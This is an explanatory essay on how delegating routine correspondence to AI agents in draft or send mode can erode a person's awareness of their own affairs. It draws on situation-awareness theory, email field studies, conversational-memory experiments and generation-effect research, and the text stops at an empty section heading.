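# Loss of situation awareness in people who delegate routine communication to AI agents

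## What does a person hand over when an AI agent answers their messages?

An AI agent for correspondence is a system that reads a person's messages and sorts them, summarises them, or drafts or sends replies. The person it communicates for is the principal, who remains responsible for what it says. People usually hand over routine communication, meaning frequent, mostly low-stakes messages such as scheduling, confirmations, status questions and simple requests. In draft mode, the agent writes a reply and the principal approves or edits it before it goes out. In send mode, the agent replies without the principal seeing each message first.

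The principal might lose what researchers who study pilots, air traffic controllers and power plant operators call situation awareness. This means knowing what is happening, understanding its significance, and being able to anticipate what comes next. The principal also supervises the agent, and someone who no longer knows the state of their own affairs will find it hard to notice that a reply is wrong. Most of the evidence on this comes from other tasks, and applying it to correspondence takes a good deal of inference.

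Suppose the owner of a small furniture workshop lets an agent answer 40 messages a day. On Monday a timber supplier writes that a load of oak will arrive later than agreed, and the agent accepts the new date. On Thursday a customer asks whether their table is still on schedule, and the agent confirms the old date. The owner reads neither message. Both replies are prompt and courteous, and only someone who knows about Monday's would see the mistake in Thursday's.

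*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out digital tasks, defines delegated work as work that an agent does on a requester's behalf and for which the agent "is accountable". That definition makes sense for scoring a system against its instructions. It is less useful to the workshop's customer, who would hold the owner responsible for a missing table and ring the owner about it.

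The survey does distinguish work that ends when the agent delivers a result from responsibilities that continue through later events. In the workshop, accepting the supplier's date looks like the first kind, since the message has been sent and the thread is quiet, but the date still matters until the table is in the customer's house. Xu and colleagues mention a test, AndroidWorld, that counts a messaging task as complete only when the phone's database holds the intended message. Both of the workshop's replies would pass if that were the only check.

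### Three levels of awareness

Mica Endsley, the human factors researcher who first formally defined situation awareness in 1988, divides it into three levels. Perception is picking up the relevant facts, comprehension is understanding what those facts together mean for one's goals, and projection is working out what will happen next. For people handling their own messages, this means working out what was said, what it commits them to, and what will follow.

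In the workshop, perception means knowing that the supplier proposed a later date and that the agent accepted it. Comprehension means realising that the workshop has given up its claim to the earlier delivery, and that the customer's table depends on that oak. Projection means foreseeing that the table will be late, that someone will have to tell the customer, and that the next job may slip too. Each level builds on the one before, but an owner can reach perception and go no further. An owner who skims "oak delivery moved" in a list of forty lines has the fact but may never connect it to the table.

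Endsley's model ties awareness to goals, so the owner doesn't need to remember the wording of a thank-you note. Forgetting most of the forty messages probably does no harm, and an owner who knew them all by heart would have gained little from the agent. But a message's importance often becomes clear only later. On Monday the new delivery date was one small change among many, and it mattered only once the customer asked their question.

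Endsley also distinguishes situation awareness, a state of knowledge, from the process of acquiring it. Reading and answering one's own mail is one such process. An agent can take over this work, but the principal still needs some of the knowledge that came from doing it. The theory doesn't rule out getting that knowledge another way, such as from a good briefing, but whether briefings are enough is an empirical question.

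Critics have complained that the concept of situation awareness is circular, because investigators use an operator's mistake as the evidence that the operator had lost awareness. Defenders reply that measures of awareness can be tested by how well they predict performance, but a meta-analysis offered in support counted only statistically significant positive correlations, which inflated the average. For correspondence, the circularity is easy to avoid. Someone could ask the workshop's owner on Wednesday when the oak is due, and a wrong answer would show a gap in knowledge whether or not anything went wrong on Thursday.

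### From sorting to sending

How much of this knowledge a person may lose depends on which parts of the work the agent does. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divide a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A machine can take over any of these stages to varying degrees. They had systems such as air traffic control in mind, but the model is still useful for messages, which it fits roughly.

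| Stage | In correspondence | What the principal still sees |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Sorting: the agent picks out the messages that need attention | The full text of the messages it picks out |
| Analysing information | Summarising: the agent condenses a thread and states what it asks for | The summary |
| Deciding | Drafting: the agent chooses an answer and words it | The proposed answer |
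| Acting | Sending: the agent replies | Whatever the agent reports, or the principal looks up |

Two of these rows involve judgments that are easy to miss. When an agent sorts messages, it has to interpret a message before leaving it at the bottom of the pile. When it drafts a reply, it makes a decision as well as choosing the wording. Had the workshop's agent drafted its Monday reply for approval, the owner would have seen a polite acceptance of the later date, but not the option of ringing a second timber merchant.

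Parasuraman and his co-authors rate automation of the decision stage on a ten-step scale, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts and ignores the person altogether. Draft mode falls around the middle, at the step where the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. Send mode covers several higher steps, where the computer acts and then always informs the person, informs them only on request, or informs them only when it determines that they should know. An owner who finds "oak delivery moved, accepted" in an evening report might think of the table. The owner in the example has no such report, and would have had to look for a change they had no reason to suspect.

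### What current assistants do

By December 2026 several large AI companies were selling agents that cover all or most of these stages. Anthropic opened a preview of Claude Duet to Pro and Max subscribers on 21 October, according to its *Release notes* (2026). The product page, *Claude Duet*, describes an agent that briefs its user every morning, drafts next steps and "then goes quiet until something needs you". In a sample conversation on the page, the owner of a chain of cafés asks the agent to send a pitch deck to an investor. The agent works in draft mode, writing the email and then asking, "Send from you?" Earlier in the conversation, the owner approves a $640 permit fee and then learns that the agent has already asked the county for an inspection on 6 or 7 November.

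The sample also contains a message similar to the workshop's Monday message. Under the label "FYI", the agent reports that the installation of an espresso machine has slipped to 10 November, four days before the café opens, and adds, "Tight, but it works." The sample is advertising, so the good outcome is unsurprising. The café's owner gets the new date (perception), but only the agent's conclusions about what the delay means (comprehension) and whether the café can open on time (projection). The owner could check those conclusions only by knowing roughly how long it takes to test the machine and train staff on it.

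OpenAI launched its equivalent, Dots, inside ChatGPT on 29 September. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents built to handle everything". *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they can send emails, browse the web and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. On 2 December the company extended them from its $100-a-month plan to the $20 one. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists uses that include routine communication, such as spotting a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helping to rearrange the shifts. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Dots will soon have their own email addresses, so that a user can copy one in on a thread. Some of the correspondence that follows might then never reach the user's inbox.

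Settings largely determine whether these products run in draft mode or send mode, and the defaults lean towards asking. When Anthropic let Claude send from Gmail, 9to5Google noted that a reply could now go out "sight-unseen", with the user choosing whether approval was necessary. By default, Claude asks before it sends, replies or forwards, according to Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you*, and the user can loosen this. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists options for connected apps that range from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", with settings in between that allow reading or low-risk actions. OpenAI gives sending an email as an example of an action that may need extra review, and it leaves "Allow all actions" out of the standard account-wide menu. But a user may find that option for a single connected account, and some approval prompts include an "Always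 allow" button. One click on that button can take a person out of draft mode for the actions it covers, with no further prompts.

Fast Company's *Your AI is emailing my AI—and nobody’s in charge* argues that people drift, without deciding to, from writing messages that a machine polishes, to skimming and sending messages that a machine drafts, to having an agent conduct exchanges they may never see. An estate agent who runs nine inboxes with an AI tool admits that she is sometimes "guilty of letting it think for me". The article's real example closest to the furniture workshop is Tyler Cadwell, who founded a glassware business in Arizona and has an agent that sorts his inbox and answers some supply chain problems on its own.

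It is unclear how common this is, because the available figures mostly concern help with writing in general. Fast Company cites a Gallup survey in which more than half of US employees used AI at work, and 51 per cent of those users named writing and editing as a purpose, making it the most common one. That is closer to a quarter of all employees, and some of their writing must be reports and slides, so the article's subtitle overstates the finding as half of all US workers using AI to write their messages. Figures for send mode would be much more useful, but the makers' announcements do not include them.

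The reasons for delegating are easier to document. Fast Company reports that Microsoft counted 117 emails and 153 chat messages a day for the average worker in 2025, far more than the workshop's 40. *Polished yet impersonal* (2025), an essay from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, puts email at about 28 per cent of working time. The replies may also improve when AI writes them. When the insurer Allstate had AI draft some 50,000 claims messages a day, Fast Company reports, the messages were clearer and more empathetic than those its staff had been sending. But people whose agents write better messages than they would can still be unaware of what they have agreed to.

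### A user who keeps the pen

The technology columnist M.G. Siegler has handed over a different part of the work than the workshop's owner did. In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026) describes using Claude Duet, ChatGPT Dots and Meta's Muse side by side, each of which sends him a morning summary of his inbox. He has also built a page in Muse that lists the messages he needs to answer, with deadlines, and the replies he is still waiting for.

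He rejects every reply the agents draft because he wants to know "what on Earth it's actually saying to people in my name", and he finds reviewing drafts tedious. At first he still checked the inbox himself. After a few months, he has become comfortable not checking it, because the agents seem good at identifying what matters.

In terms of the four stages, Siegler has delegated acquiring and analysing information and kept deciding and acting. He knows what he has promised because he wrote it himself. He doesn't see what the agents leave out, and once he stops looking at the inbox he has little chance of discovering how much that is. He jokes that his excuse for an unanswered email is that his agent didn't flag it. The column is one enthusiast's report and contains no count of missed messages, so it cannot show that he misses more than he did when he snoozed emails by hand. It does show that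 refusing drafts protects only part of a person's awareness. With Siegler's arrangement, the workshop's owner would have avoided Thursday's mistake if the agent had put the supplier's message on the list, but might well have repeated it otherwise.

Some developers would regard the transfer of awareness as the purpose of using an agent. Google Labs, writing about tools for programmers, argues that people cannot keep everything in view and that "the burden of situational awareness must fall on the agent". People would then spend their time on steering and judgement. An agent that had connected Monday's message to Thursday's would have got the reply right, and better agents will presumably do so more often. But the argument holds only if the agent is so reliable that nobody has to catch its failures, or if there is some other way of catching them. People also need knowledge to steer. An owner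 deciding whether to accept a rush order has to know when the oak is coming, or at least know to ask.

### Three possible losses

People who worry about delegating correspondence tend to conflate three things a person might lose. The first is knowledge of their own affairs, such as whether a delivery of oak is late. The second is attention to the agent, which they lose when they stop checking what it sends. The third is the ability to write well without help.

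Each of these three losses can occur without the others. An owner who reads a full report every evening may know how matters stand but never open a sent message to check that the report is accurate. Siegler keeps up his writing but pays less and less attention to the sorting. The three losses also relate to different research. Loss of knowledge connects to the generation effect, people's better memory for material they produced themselves, and to the out-of-the-loop problem, the difficulty of taking over a process that automation has been running. Loss of attention connects to automation complacency, which is checking a system less than its errors and the stakes warrant.

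HIIG's essay describes loss of skill, jarring mismatches of tone or feeling, and a growing distance from the recipient as three consequences of using AI for email. It argues, without measuring any decline, that people who rely on AI for email may struggle to find words in a sensitive exchange or a face-to-face meeting. Under the same heading, it also argues that "writing is thinking", which concerns more than skill. For example, writing an email to co-authors makes the essay's author consider which parts of a paper still need work and who should do them. Someone who has an AI write that email may remain just as good at writing but know less about the current state of the paper.

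Supervising an agent depends on knowledge and attention, so the discussion from here on focuses on them. A furniture maker who has become clumsy at writing letters can still catch Thursday's mistake, as long as they know about the oak and look at the reply.

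## What do people learn from answering their own messages?

An owner who answered their own mail would have read about the oak on Monday, but they might have forgotten it by Thursday. How much people lose by delegating depends on whether routine messages contain anything worth knowing, and on how much of it they remember when they handle the messages themselves. Field studies of email show fairly clearly what the messages contain. The evidence on retention calls for more caution because it comes mostly from laboratory experiments with spoken conversation.

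### Email as a record of unfinished business

Whittaker and Sidner (1996), in *Email Overload*, interviewed 20 office workers at the software company Lotus for an hour or two each, and measured the mailboxes of 18 of them. The workers let messages build up in their inboxes instead of reading each one once, answering it if necessary, and then filing or deleting it. The inboxes held about 1,600 messages on average, based on the paper's figures for different types of user (the overall average it gives, 2,482, doesn't fit those figures). Many of the messages were unfinished business, such as tasks to do, half-read documents and conversations awaiting an answer. People used the inbox to see whether they owed someone a reply or someone owed them one.

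They also relied on coming across these messages by accident. One worker described "serendipitous tripping over it again" as a way of being reminded. Five people had tried moving unfinished business into a special folder, and four gave up because they had to remember to open it. The fifth rearranged her screen so that the folder was directly above her new mail.

Some messages stayed in the inbox because their readers couldn't yet tell whether they mattered. A woman who had just started a new job saved messages about servers and infrastructure that she didn't understand, and later used them for a presentation. Similarly, the timber supplier's message looked minor until the customer wrote. An agent that sorts messages as they arrive has to judge their importance when the least information is available.

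In *E-mail as Habitat*, Ducheneaut and Bellotti (2001) found much the same in 28 interviews at a large research centre, a 150-person animation company and a six-person design firm. Their interviewees received an average of 42 messages a day, about as many as the furniture workshop. Of them, 83 per cent left messages in the inbox as reminders, 79 per cent used email to assign responsibilities, and 72 per cent used it to make decisions. Earlier interviews by one of the two researchers had shown that people also managed their contacts through email by sorting messages by name.

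These samples are small, the people in them worked with computers all day, and the percentages come from what they told an interviewer. But when Fisher, Brush and colleagues examined 600 mailboxes at a high-tech company for *Revisiting Whittaker & Sidner's "Email Overload" Ten Years Later* (2006), inboxes were still roughly the same size as in 1996.

None of these researchers tested what people knew about their own affairs, but their findings suggest that much of that knowledge was in people's inboxes rather than their memories. So an agent that clears the inbox may remove reminders that its user depends on, even if the user would never have remembered the messages unaided. Whittaker and Sidner's participants saw this problem with much cruder software, and didn't want a program to file messages before they had seen them because they wouldn't know the messages existed. That objection applies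 however good the filter is. Most of Ducheneaut and Bellotti's interviewees thought that no filter could handle two-thirds of their mail, but that opinion is out of date, since the filters of 2001 mostly matched senders' addresses and an AI agent can read the message.

### Mintzberg's dilemma of delegation

Even before email, managers had trouble passing on what they knew. In the 1960s the management scholar Henry Mintzberg recorded a week's work by five chief executives. *The Manager's Job* (Mintzberg, 1975) combines these observations with other people's studies of managers, from factory foremen to street gang leaders. Mintzberg concluded that managers hear from so many people that they know more about the organisation than any one subordinate does. Much of this information is spoken and never written down. Schenck (2021), in a blog post, quotes Mintzberg's conclusion that an organisation's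 strategic data bank is "in the minds of its managers" and not in its computers.

This leads to what Mintzberg calls the dilemma of delegation. HPO Center's *Managing by Mintzberg*, a review of one of his later books, describes it as the problem of delegating tasks that depend on personal, verbal and confidential information. A manager can hand over the task without that information and accept worse results, spend a long time explaining it, or keep the task and be overworked. Mintzberg's *The Inescapable Conundrums of Managing* (2023) still lists delegating among eight basic difficulties of the job.

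Mintzberg chose to study the pace and nature of managers' work, and by his own account was less interested in how issues unfolded over the long term. His week of observation is better evidence that managers collect information than that they later need it. Schenck suspects that some of the argument is out of date, which seems right for correspondence. The supplier's new date is in writing, so an agent with access to the mailbox can find it without a briefing. But the owner would still have to tell the agent anything they heard by telephone, such as that this customer is giving the table as a wedding present and can't take it late.

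Mintzberg was concerned with knowledge that the manager has and the delegate lacks. When an AI agent answers the mail, the reverse problem also arises, because new information reaches the agent first and somebody has to pass it on to the principal. The workshop's owner still remembers what they knew before delegating, but some of it is out of date.

### Human assistants and AI agents

Executives have long shared their mailboxes with secretaries and chiefs of staff who answer on their behalf, so a person can presumably delegate a lot of correspondence without losing track of their affairs. But a good human assistant also remembers what happened, answers the executive's questions about it, and brings up important matters without being asked.

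An agent can answer factual questions as well as a human assistant can, and often faster. If the owner asks when the oak is due, an agent that can search the mailbox should find the answer in seconds, at any hour. Asking it why it accepted the later date may be less useful because the agent, like a person, may give a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. In either case, the owner has to know there is something to ask about.

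An agent with access to the whole mailbox can retrieve the exact wording of a message from years ago, which no secretary could do from memory. But it can draw only on the accounts and files its user has connected. A secretary who works in the building may also have taken the supplier's phone call and walked past the half-built table that morning.

Volunteering what matters is the hardest of these for an agent to match. Current agents do attempt it. In Anthropic's sample conversation, the agent tells the café's owner about the delayed espresso machine without being asked. To do this reliably, an agent has to work out which few of forty messages affect its user's plans. The workshop's agent handled both the supplier's message and the customer's but did not connect them. A chief of staff may have spent years learning what worries the boss, partly by watching how the boss reacts to news. An agent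 can learn preferences too, and might already do better than a temp in their first week. This comparison is inferred from what assistants and agents can each see and hear, and a trial comparing the two could overturn it.

### How much people remember of a conversation

People who handle their own communication still forget most of it. In 1984 the communication researchers Laura Stafford and John Daly had 128 people hold seven-minute conversations, then asked them five minutes later to recall what they could. According to a review by Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin (2018), participants recalled the gist of 10 per cent of the "idea units", the smallest pieces of meaning that carry information or feeling. The best participant recalled 40 per cent and the worst recalled nothing. Stafford, Burggraf and Sharkey (1987) found that recall fell from about 10 per cent immediately after a conversation to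 4 per cent a month later.

These figures probably understate what people could recall when they needed it. Participants had to remember the conversation without prompts, whereas in daily life something often reminds them. Benoit and Benoit (1988), in *Conversational memory employing cued and free recall*, found that people recalled about five times as much when they had cues. The customer's question on Thursday is such a cue. It might well remind an owner of the supplier's message if they had read it and not thought of it since, but it can't remind an owner who never read it.

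The percentages also count every idea equally, so a remark about the weather counts as much as a delivery date. This is a problem for routine communication, because people remember jokes and out-of-place remarks better than mundane content, and they tend to keep the gist and lose the details. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin retell the case of John Dean, the White House counsel who testified about his conversations with President Nixon during Watergate. When the psychologist Ulric Neisser compared the testimony with tape recordings, he judged Dean right about the fundamentals and wrong about many details. Dean placed one crucial conversation on 13 March 1973, but it took place on 21 March. The eight-day error did little harm to the case against Nixon, but the same error about the delivery date of a table would matter a great deal to the person expecting it.

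How much people remember of a conversation also depends on their part in it. Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering conversation in group settings*, studied 20 groups of three people. In each group, two people talked for five minutes while the third sat equally close by, playing chess against a computer. They then changed places until each pair had talked. After a 20-minute video, the researchers unexpectedly asked all three to write down everything they could remember. People recalled 29.8 per cent of the ideas they had expressed themselves, 22.9 per cent of those their partner had expressed to them, and 12.1 per cent of those they had overheard.

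The chess player is only loosely comparable to a principal whose agent is handling the mail. The overhearers did worse partly because they were busy with a game and perhaps uninterested in the topic, and the experiment cannot separate these causes from the effect of not taking part. Some overhearers remembered as much as some of the people who were talking, with the best overhearer reaching 37.7 per cent. The overhearers could also hear everything, whereas a principal may see none of the exchange in send mode.

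The evidence that people remember their own words better than other people's is weaker than the evidence that they recall little overall. Brown-Schmidt and colleagues cite other experiments that tested this advantage, including one of their own from 2023 and one by Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly from 1979. It is unwise to compare rows of this table because the conversations and the scoring differed.

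| Experiment | Delay before recall | Own ideas recalled | Partner's ideas recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Sicoly, 1979 | 3 to 4 days | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| Benoit and Benoit, 1988 | 7 minutes | 15% | 17% |
| Brown-Schmidt and colleagues, 2023 | 1 week | 16.7% | 12.7% |
| Brown-Schmidt and colleagues, 2024 | 20 minutes | 29.8% | 22.9% |

Benoit and Benoit found that people given cues remembered more of their own words than of their partner's, but found no reliable difference without cues. Stafford, Burggraf and Sharkey found that people recalled more of what their partner had said. One proposed explanation for the disagreement is that people in a casual chat find some of their own remarks too trivial to report. If so, the memory advantage for one's own words may be weakest for the messages people are most willing to delegate.

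### Remembering whom one told

Keeping track of commitments also requires destination memory, which is memory of whom one told what. Gopie and MacLeod (2009) tested it with 60 students in *Destination Memory*. Half of the students told 50 facts aloud to pictures of 50 famous people, one fact to each. The other half saw a famous face and then read a fact that the person was supposedly telling them. Both groups later had to pick out the original pairs of facts and faces from shuffled ones.

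Students who had received the facts accepted 80 per cent of the genuine pairs and 20 per cent of the shuffled ones. Those who had told the facts accepted 74 per cent and 30 per cent. Subtracting the false acceptances gives scores of 0.60 and 0.44. The two groups recognised the facts themselves about equally well, so the tellers had trouble connecting a fact with its recipient. Gopie and MacLeod attribute this to speakers focusing their attention on themselves and what they are saying. In support, they found that scores fell to 0.21 when students told facts about themselves, and rose from 0.36 to 0.50 when students said the famous person's name first. Most emails begin with the recipient's name, but people who type it out of habit may not pay much attention to the recipient.

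Composing the information themselves doesn't seem to help people remember whom they told. Pinto and Albuquerque (2023), in *The influence of information generation on destination memory*, had 31 people tell familiar proverbs to famous faces, and found no significant difference in destination memory between proverbs the participants had generated themselves and proverbs they had passed on. A sample that small could miss a modest effect. Still, an owner who writes every reply themselves could easily remember promising someone a table by the 14th and be wrong about which customer it was. They can look it up in their email if they realise they are unsure.

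### From conversation to correspondence

Email differs from these conversations in ways that could make it easier or harder to remember. People writing an email can pause, reread the other person's message and revise their own, which might help them remember the exchange. But email lacks some of the features that make speech memorable. Diachek and Brown-Schmidt (2024), in *Linguistic features of spontaneous speech predict conversational recall*, studied 59 pairs of people and found that they remembered a remark better when it came with an "um" or drew an "okay" from the listener.

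Conversations also keep related ideas together. *The organization of memory for conversation* (Evans, Polyn and colleagues, 2025) reports on people who were asked to recall a 15-minute conversation. They tended to recall ideas in the order they had come up, particularly within a topic. Email arrives in pieces, and Whittaker and Sidner's participants complained of having to pick out a conversation from the unrelated mail around it. The stakes can differ too, since a furniture maker needs to remember when the wood is coming, while students chatting about television had no reason to expect that they would need the information again. People probably remember only part of their email, but the figures of 10 and 30 per cent can't be assumed to apply to it.

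That limits how much people can lose by delegating. The workshop's owner loses nothing when an agent handles messages that they would have forgotten by Thursday and never needed. The oak is different because an owner who had dealt with the supplier personally might have remembered the new date when the customer asked, or noticed the supplier's message still in the inbox. Neither was certain, but both are unlikely for an owner whose agent has answered and cleared away both messages.

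## Do people remember less of a message they did not write?

In draft mode, the workshop's owner would have seen the new date for the oak on Monday, just as if they had written the reply themselves. But they would be less likely to remember it on Thursday if people remember what they write better than what they only read. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s, mostly with lists of words, and a few researchers have recently tested it with text from chatbots.

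### Words people read and words people produce

Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, gave 24 students at the University of Toronto 100 cards each. Half of the students read complete pairs of words, such as "rapid" and "fast". The others saw "rapid" and the letter "f" and had to supply a synonym. Other cards called for an opposite, a rhyme, an associated word or a member of the same category. Everyone said both words aloud. The clues left so little choice that the second group nearly always came up with the words the first group saw. This mattered because people who choose freely might choose words they find easy to remember.

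The students then had to pick each word out of a group of three. Those who had produced the words recognised more of them and were more confident in their answers. In later experiments, the advantage also appeared when the same students did both tasks, when they had to recall the words without options to choose from, and when nobody had warned them about a test. The effect is more likely to apply to correspondence because it doesn't depend on a warning, since people answering a supplier don't expect to be tested on their reply.

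In an experiment with rhyming pairs, producing a word rather than reading it helped students recognise that word later, but did not help them recognise the word that had prompted it. A follow-up that tested recall gave a less clear result. Students recalled 68 per cent of the words they had produced and 61 per cent of those they had read, while the corresponding figures for the prompts were 53 and 51 per cent. The 7-point advantage for the produced words was not statistically reliably larger than the 2-point advantage for their prompts.

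An incoming message is a little like a prompt, so if the rhyming result holds for email, an owner who writes "No problem, thanks for letting me know" may remember replying but not the date the supplier gave. If the owner repeated the date in the reply, they would produce the fact they will need.

The effect has held up well since 1978, though it is moderate in size. Bertsch, Pesta and colleagues (2007), in a meta-analysis also called *The generation effect*, combined 445 results from 86 studies and found that people who generated material outscored those who read it by an average of 0.40 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who generated the material would outscore a randomly chosen reader about 61 per cent of the time.

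### Effort, meaning and attention

Researchers disagree about why producing something helps people remember it. *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint* (McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues, 2020) weighed seven theories against 310 experiments. Three of the main ideas are that producing a word takes more effort, that it makes people think about meaning, and that it draws their attention away from material they only read. Each has different implications for someone who approves an agent's drafts.

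The most intuitive explanation is mental effort. Grudzien and Unsworth (2025), in *Investigating a mental effort explanation of the generation effect using pupillometry*, tested it by measuring people's pupils, which widen with concentration. They showed 41 students some complete word pairs and some whose second word was missing its vowels. The students' pupils widened more for the incomplete words, and they later recalled 54 per cent of those and 49 per cent of the complete ones. In another experiment, though, extra difficulty didn't improve recall. Students recalled 58 per cent of words that were easy to work out, 50 per cent of words that were difficult, and 43 per cent of words they had only read. If that carries over to correspondence, an owner needn't work hard on a reply to remember it better than one they had only read.

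Some evidence suggests that the generation effect depends on meaning. According to *From Thought to Senses* (Ritchie and Wilbiks, 2026), the 2020 meta-analysis found the effect for words and numbers but not for made-up words, which have no meaning. But Slamecka and Graf found it even when students only had to supply a rhyme, which takes little thought about what a word means.

The attention explanation poses the biggest problem for the research itself, because many experiments have the same person generate some items and read others. That person may concentrate on the words they have to produce and neglect the rest. The words they produced may also interfere with recalling the others. Hirshman and Bjork (1988) concluded from a series of experiments that this design exaggerates the effect, and that no single mechanism could account for it.

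The meta-analyses support the warning. Grudzien and Unsworth report that in McCurdy and colleagues' data, generating items instead of reading them raised the share remembered by 14.4 percentage points when the same people did both tasks, but by only 7.3 points when separate groups did them. The earlier meta-analysis found a similar gap, with advantages of 0.50 and 0.28 standard deviations. With an advantage of 0.28, the average person who generated items remembered more than about 61% of the people who read them.

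Grudzien and Unsworth also ran an experiment in which separate groups of 41 students either read or generated the words, and the effect disappeared. Both groups recalled 56 per cent of the words, although the generators' pupils had widened more, a sign of extra effort. Students who only read recalled more than students in the mixed experiment did of the words they read (56 per cent against 49), while recall of generated words was about the same in both experiments. Grudzien and Unsworth did not test this comparison, and the two experiments used different students, but the pattern is what one would expect if people in a mixed task neglect what they only have to read.

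### Writing some messages and delegating others

Someone who uses an agent will often write some replies themselves and delegate the rest, which resembles the mixed experiments more than the separate ones. Partial delegation may therefore leave the delegated messages especially poorly remembered, because they compete for attention with messages the person has to compose. This is an inference from experiments on word lists. It also implies, oddly, that someone who delegated every reply and read every draft carefully might remember each draft better than someone who delegated half of their replies.

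The inference may not carry over at full strength. In the experiments, the two kinds of item arrive seconds apart, whereas an owner may write to a customer in the morning and approve a draft after lunch. People also tend to delegate dull messages, which they might have forgotten even if they had written them. But the word-list experiments may also underestimate how much an agent's user forgets, because Grudzien and Unsworth's readers looked at each pair for five seconds and knew that a test was coming. An owner who clicks through a dozen drafts may not read them that attentively, and one whose agent is in send mode may not read them at all.

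Typing may also make a difference, since many of the classic experiments had people speak their answers. Ritchie and Wilbiks had 84 students generate or read word pairs by ear, on screen, or both together. They found a generation effect when the words were heard or spoken, but none when students read silently and typed, which is how most people answer email. This does not establish that typed replies bring no benefit, because students came up with the intended word only about 41 per cent of the time, and least often in the silent condition. Many were therefore tested later on words they had never produced or seen. Ritchie and Wilbiks also note that earlier silent experiments did find an effect, only slightly smaller than in the spoken ones.

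Complexity is another limit. Chen, Castro-Alonso and colleagues (2018), in *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials*, argue that generating answers helps people learn simple, separate facts, such as foreign words, but may not help, or may even hinder learning, when they must hold many connected pieces in mind at once. Their example is a beginner solving an equation that an expert can treat as a single familiar item.

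Most routine messages are simple, so this limit may seldom apply to them. Even when late oak delays a table and the late table delays the next job, a furniture maker probably knows the sequence well enough to keep it in mind while writing. But someone in their first week of running the workshop might learn more from reading a well-explained draft than from struggling to write their own.

### Remembering who wrote what

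An owner might remember that the workshop accepted a later date but not whether they or the agent made that decision. This is a question of source memory, which is memory of where information came from, including whether one produced it oneself. In one of Slamecka and Graf's experiments, when students recognised a word, they correctly said whether they had generated or read it 74 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

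In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to draft mode. They asked 184 adults in the US and Britain to come up with ideas for eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans or helping a company's staff resist phishing emails. Each person entered five ideas of one to three keywords for each problem, then added a sentence explaining each of the 40 ideas. Participants had a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, so everyone worked in all four combinations. When they had the chatbot, they had to paste in its text and could type only to delete, and when they did not, the software blocked pasting.

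About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each one, they said whether they remembered working on it and, if so, whether they had come up with the idea and the wording alone or with AI. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the second session would be about remembering their earlier work.

| Idea | Sentence | Remembered working on it | Right about the idea's source | Right about the sentence's source |
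|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 97.6% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With AI | Own | 97.3% | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Own | With AI | 94.7% | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 87.9% | 79.3% | 89.2% |

These percentages are estimates from a statistical model. The 97.6 per cent figure appears to be an error, since the paper's other figures imply about 98.3 per cent, though the difference barely affects the result. People were less likely to remember working on something when AI had supplied both the idea and the words, but they still remembered it nearly nine times out of ten.

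The test by Zindulka and colleagues was fairly easy because the sentence was on the screen, so no one had to recall what it said without seeing it. On Thursday the workshop's owner would have to do something closer to unaided recall, since the customer's message mentions a table but not the oak. How much AI drafting affects that kind of recall is still unknown, and it can't be inferred from the ten-point drop in recognition.

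When participants wrote a sentence based on the chatbot's idea, they correctly identified the idea's source only 37.7 per cent of the time. That is worse than guessing, so they usually took the chatbot's idea for their own. People may feel that an idea is theirs once they have developed it in their own words.

Another possible explanation is that participants used the style of a sentence to judge both who had the idea and who wrote the sentence. More than half said that style sometimes helped them decide. Someone who thought a sentence sounded like their own writing, and concluded that the idea was theirs too, would be right only when the same source had supplied both. Zindulka and colleagues doubt that style explains much of their result, since people usually do little better than chance at spotting AI-written text. But these participants were comparing the chatbot's prose with their own,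 which may be easier.

Participants also overestimated how often they had identified the source correctly, by an average of 12 per cent for ideas and 6 per cent for sentences. When they had written up a chatbot's idea, their average confidence about where it came from was 80 out of 100, and they were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. They also claimed to remember working on about a quarter of the solutions they had never seen. A principal could likewise be confident but wrong about having approved a particular reply.

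The four combinations correspond roughly to different ways of using an agent in draft mode. If an owner tells the agent to accept the later date and lets it word the message, the owner supplies the idea and the agent supplies the sentence. These roles are reversed when the owner takes the agent's suggestion and rewrites it. If the results carry over, rewriting would help the owner remember that the exchange took place, but might leave them thinking they had decided to accept the date themselves. They might then assume they had considered the customer's table before deciding. An owner who remembered that the agent had chosen to accept would have more reason to check.

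Send mode is further from what the experiment tested. Participants read the chatbot's output, chose what to use and pasted it in themselves, which is more work than clicking "approve". Zindulka and colleagues expect that people would remember even less if the AI made the decisions on its own, but did not test this. Their participants also had no personal stake in the answers.

People who only read AI text may not register where it came from. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, showed 101 German speakers 84 trivia statements on mock-ups of six websites, three with text by AI and three with text by people. In a surprise test, participants recognised most of the statements. Metzger and colleagues used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing, and estimated that when participants had forgotten the exact website, they still remembered that a source was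 human about 12 per cent of the time, compared with zero for AI sources.

Participants hardly ever remembered the exact website either, so they may have paid no attention to sources, which people have little reason to notice when reading trivia. The same inattention would matter more with an agent that summarises mail. An owner might remember the day the oak is due but not whether they read it in the supplier's message or in the agent's summary, which could be wrong.

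### The essay study and its critics

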